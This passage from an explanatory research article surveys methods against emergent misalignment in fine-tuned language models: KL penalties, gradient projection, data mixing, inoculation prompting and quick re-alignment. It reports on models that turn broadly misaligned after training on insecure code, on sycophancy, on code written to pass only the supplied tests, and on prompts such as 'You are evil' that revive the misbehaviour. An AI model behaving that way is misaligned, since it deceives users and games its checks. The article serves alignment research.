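KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y | x) · log [p₀(y | x) / p(y | x)]

with the sum running over every possible next token y. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows faster than the difference between them. Suppose the original model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A shift to 85% and 15% costs 0.011, while a shift to 50% and 50% costs 0.37, about 34 times as much for a change eight times as large.

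One possible reason for the better result is that an ordinary training example specifies a single answer, whereas the penalty covers the probabilities of all possible answers. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner had work on sycophancy also did much better once they could add a term of this kind. But the penalty can also preserve mistakes, because it works against the correction on any inputs in A where the original model follows the unintended rule.

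The other methods were more elaborate, and none beat the simple penalty. One penalised changes in the network's internal activity on the alignment data. Gradient projection removed from each training step the part that lay along the gradient a of the alignment data, replacing the task gradient g with

g − (⟨g, a⟩ / ‖a‖²) · a

so that, to a first approximation, the step left the loss on the alignment data unchanged. With every method, the researchers still had to trade some performance on the task for better behaviour elsewhere, although longer training with the penalty reduced the conflict.

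The choice of alignment data also mattered. In the test with greatest common divisors, only alignment data about greatest common divisors reduced false agreement on that subject, and examples from more distant subjects did not. These results varied widely between runs. In the medical test, where results varied little, a more diverse set of safety examples worked better than the original set.

Mixing can work if the good examples make up a larger share. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that insecure code caused emergent misalignment only when it made up at least 75% of a mixture. Azarbal and colleagues' alignment data were less than a quarter the size of their training data, so their failure with mixing is consistent with that threshold. However, Dubiński and colleagues showed with a mixture containing 20% insecure code that mixing can fail even below the threshold.

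### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Sometimes a trainer needs data that contain an unwanted trait because they also teach something useful. With inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction to show the trait during training and removes it when the model goes into use. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a version in which a program adds one of three such instructions, chosen at random for each training example, to the start of the user's first message.

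The earlier formula for the small picture learner suggests why this could work. Each change was proportional to y − p, the gap between the right answer and the learner's current probability. Suppose a model gives an answer with the unwanted trait 2% of the time without an instruction and 90% of the time with one. The gap is 0.98 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. Training with the instruction should therefore change the model much less, and part of the change that does occur depends on the instruction.

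The *Inoculation Prompting* paper that studied code written to pass only the supplied test gives a more general version of this argument. Training makes a model show a trait as strongly as the training data reward. If the instruction already makes the model show the trait that strongly, nothing remains to be learned, and the trait should stay as rare as before in contexts without the instruction. This argument assumes that training fits the data as well as possible.

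The theory predicts that an instruction that elicits the trait more strongly before training should leave less of it afterwards, and the researchers' experimental results matched this prediction. A trainer can therefore compare instructions by how strongly they elicit the trait, without a training run for each. By the same reasoning, if an instruction also elicits the skill that the trainer wants to teach, the model may not learn to use that skill without the instruction.

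Betley and colleagues' third control, in which users asked for insecure code, resembles inoculation and also avoided broad misbehaviour. But an inoculated model can still misbehave under some instructions. In the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, "You are evil" brought the misbehaviour back. "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" each brought some of it back, though neither mentions evil. A product that describes its assistant as a programmer could therefore trigger the misbehaviour by accident.

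The method also fails if the instruction doesn't elicit the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often elicited neither the harmful answers in the training data nor broader misalignment, possibly because the original model refused to follow them. The researchers generated ten new wordings and chose the best, which told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". This worked better, but in three other set-ups the instructions elicited the traits only weakly, as the researchers had expected. An instruction also can't prevent a side effect that nobody has foreseen, such as those in Ye and colleagues' most surprising datasets.

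### How few examples reverse emergent misalignment

The shared weight that spreads misbehaviour can also spread its correction. In the calculation above, training on insecure code alone left scores of 1 for code and 0.9 for other subjects. If the trainer then trains only on harmless answers about cooking until the cooking score reaches 0, the shared weight p falls from 0.3 to 0.03. The score for medicine drops to 0.09 and the score for code to 0.19, although the new data include neither subject.

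Wang and colleagues found a similarly efficient reversal in real models, where fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment. The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As reports that about 120 examples, over 30 training steps, were enough in some cases. Betley and colleagues add that the harmless examples reduced misalignment even when they came from a narrow task in another subject.

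Later work also reports that the visible misbehaviour disappears quickly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on harmful and harmless data. After the switch to harmless data, misalignment fell sharply within five steps, or 40 examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that researchers have shown several ways to re-align a model quickly.

There is less agreement about what misbehaviour remains after correction. Most of these tests use ordinary questions, so they would miss the misbehaviour that coding cues still triggered in Dubiński and colleagues' re-aligned models. The small learner's score similarly stays highest for code, the subject of the original harmful data.

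*An Emergent Mirage* also found that further training on harmful data could misalign a re-aligned model again, but that alone doesn't show that the first correction was superficial.
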